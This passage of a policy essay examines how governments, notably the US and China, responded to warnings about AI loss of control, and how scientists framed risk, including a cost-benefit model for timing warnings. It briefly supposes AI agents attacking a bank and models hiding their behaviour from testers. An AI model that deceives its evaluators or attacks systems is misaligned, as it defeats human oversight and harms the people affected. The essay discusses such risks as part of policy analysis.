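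Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, changed his position more. In June, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

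The dialogue still fits American interests quite well. Bessent said it was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Neither country has to restrict its own companies to get that benefit. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This agreement again concerns how armies use AI, not whether people could lose control of it. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

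Self-interest explains why some governments heeded the warnings about as well as it explains why others dismissed them, though selfish reasons for heeding a warning do not make it false. Most of the leaders who signed the September call run countries with no leading AI company, so they would lose little from strict rules. Britain wanted a diplomatic role. Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" between rival powers and promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

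### Scientists or incidents?

The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the warnings to move governments. Bengio's 2025 briefing does not seem to have moved any permanent member of the Security Council, but within about ten weeks of the break-in, France had put the subject before the Council and a French diplomatic source was speaking of "the existential threat" that AI poses to global security. António Guterres asked the United States and China to hold talks like those between the Cold War rivals, but the two governments were already discussing a communication channel, so his request did not start those discussions.

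The company heads are another possible cause. The British foreign secretary told the Council that the people giving the warning were right, and identified them as the technology's founders. Bengio spoke at the same meeting, but he had said much the same a year earlier without that effect. The executives' warning was news partly because they had money to lose. The executives were responding to the break-in, so their influence is hard to separate from the effect of the break-in itself.

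Scientists probably had more influence on how governments understood the event. Without three years of argument about loss of control, ministers might well have treated it as an ordinary hack at a careless company, which is roughly how LeCun sees it. An incident channel also resembles the sharing of incident reports that scientists proposed at the Venice dialogue in 2024. But governments already had military hotlines to copy, so the similarity is weak evidence that the idea came from the scientists.

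### How the scientists adapted

Scientists in official roles have become careful about how they describe the danger. Bengio left the word "extinction" out of his 2025 speech to the Council, and the UN Panel's September brief gave no probability for a severe loss of control. The International AI Safety Report covers fraud, faked images and cyberattacks before loss of control.

Cautious wording helps with undecided delegates, but it does not stop politicians from replying to whichever warning is easiest to mock. The Panel had claimed only that a dangerous mechanism had appeared outside a laboratory, so critics could not refute it by pointing out that nobody had died. Trump ignored that claim and answered a much stronger one, that AI would "kill us all". The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had said nearly that two weeks earlier.

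Starting with present harms gives a sceptical minister something to agree with and partly answers the developing countries' complaint, but a hurried reader may think loss of control is a minor concern.

Leaving out probabilities is the most debatable choice. There is no agreed method for estimating them, so any number would invite dispute. But readers want to know how likely the harm is, and they will supply a figure or an adjective if the scientists do not. The Associated Press said a new UN science report warned of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic harm. If that report was the September brief, "slight" was probably the reporters' own word. A panel could avoid this by publishing the range of its members' estimates and stating plainly that they are opinions.

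Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticized both sides at the Assembly. He thought Guterres's talk of "killer robots" turned the issue into a science-fiction film, while Trump had turned it into a nonissue. He wanted a debate about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. Scientists are better equipped for that debate than for one about the odds of extinction.

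### A warning too early or too late

Scientists face their own version of the evidence dilemma, because if they speak early and are wrong, they will find it harder to get a hearing next time. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, and q the chance that a warning leads governments to prevent that loss. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, including damaged credibility. Warning is then worthwhile if

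p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

which is true when p is above C / (C + qL). Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss is 100 times the cost of a false alarm. If a warning has a 10% chance of working, scientists should speak once they think the danger is at least 9% likely. If it has only a 2% chance, the threshold rises to 33%. That probably exaggerates the change, because a warning that governments ignore also leads to fewer needless precautions. But it shows why credibility matters even to someone who cares only about preventing the catastrophe.

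Officials in other fields have both acted on warnings that proved wrong and dismissed dangers that proved real. In 1976 American health officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some people developed a rare nerve disorder linked to the vaccine, and public trust suffered. In 2009, after months of tremors around the Italian town of L'Aquila, an official told residents that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. The American government could stop its vaccination programme once it saw the mistake, but when the mistake in L'Aquila became clear, it was too late to correct it.

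That difference is a good reason to warn early about permanent harms, but it does not justify every warning. Putting a date on a forecast is especially risky for the person making it, even when the forecast is sound. Studies now suggest the world will pass 1.5°C within the next few years, so the 2018 report was roughly right, but Trump could still present its "12 years" as a failed prediction because people remembered the deadline and forgot what it was for.

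AI researchers have attached several dates to their warnings. Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hinton told Congress that it had perhaps a year to act. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, politicians will probably quote Coxon's date against scientists who never gave one, including the members of the UN Panel. Conditional warnings are safer because officials can check the condition and it does not expire. One example is that developers should not release a model if it can hide its behaviour from the people testing it.
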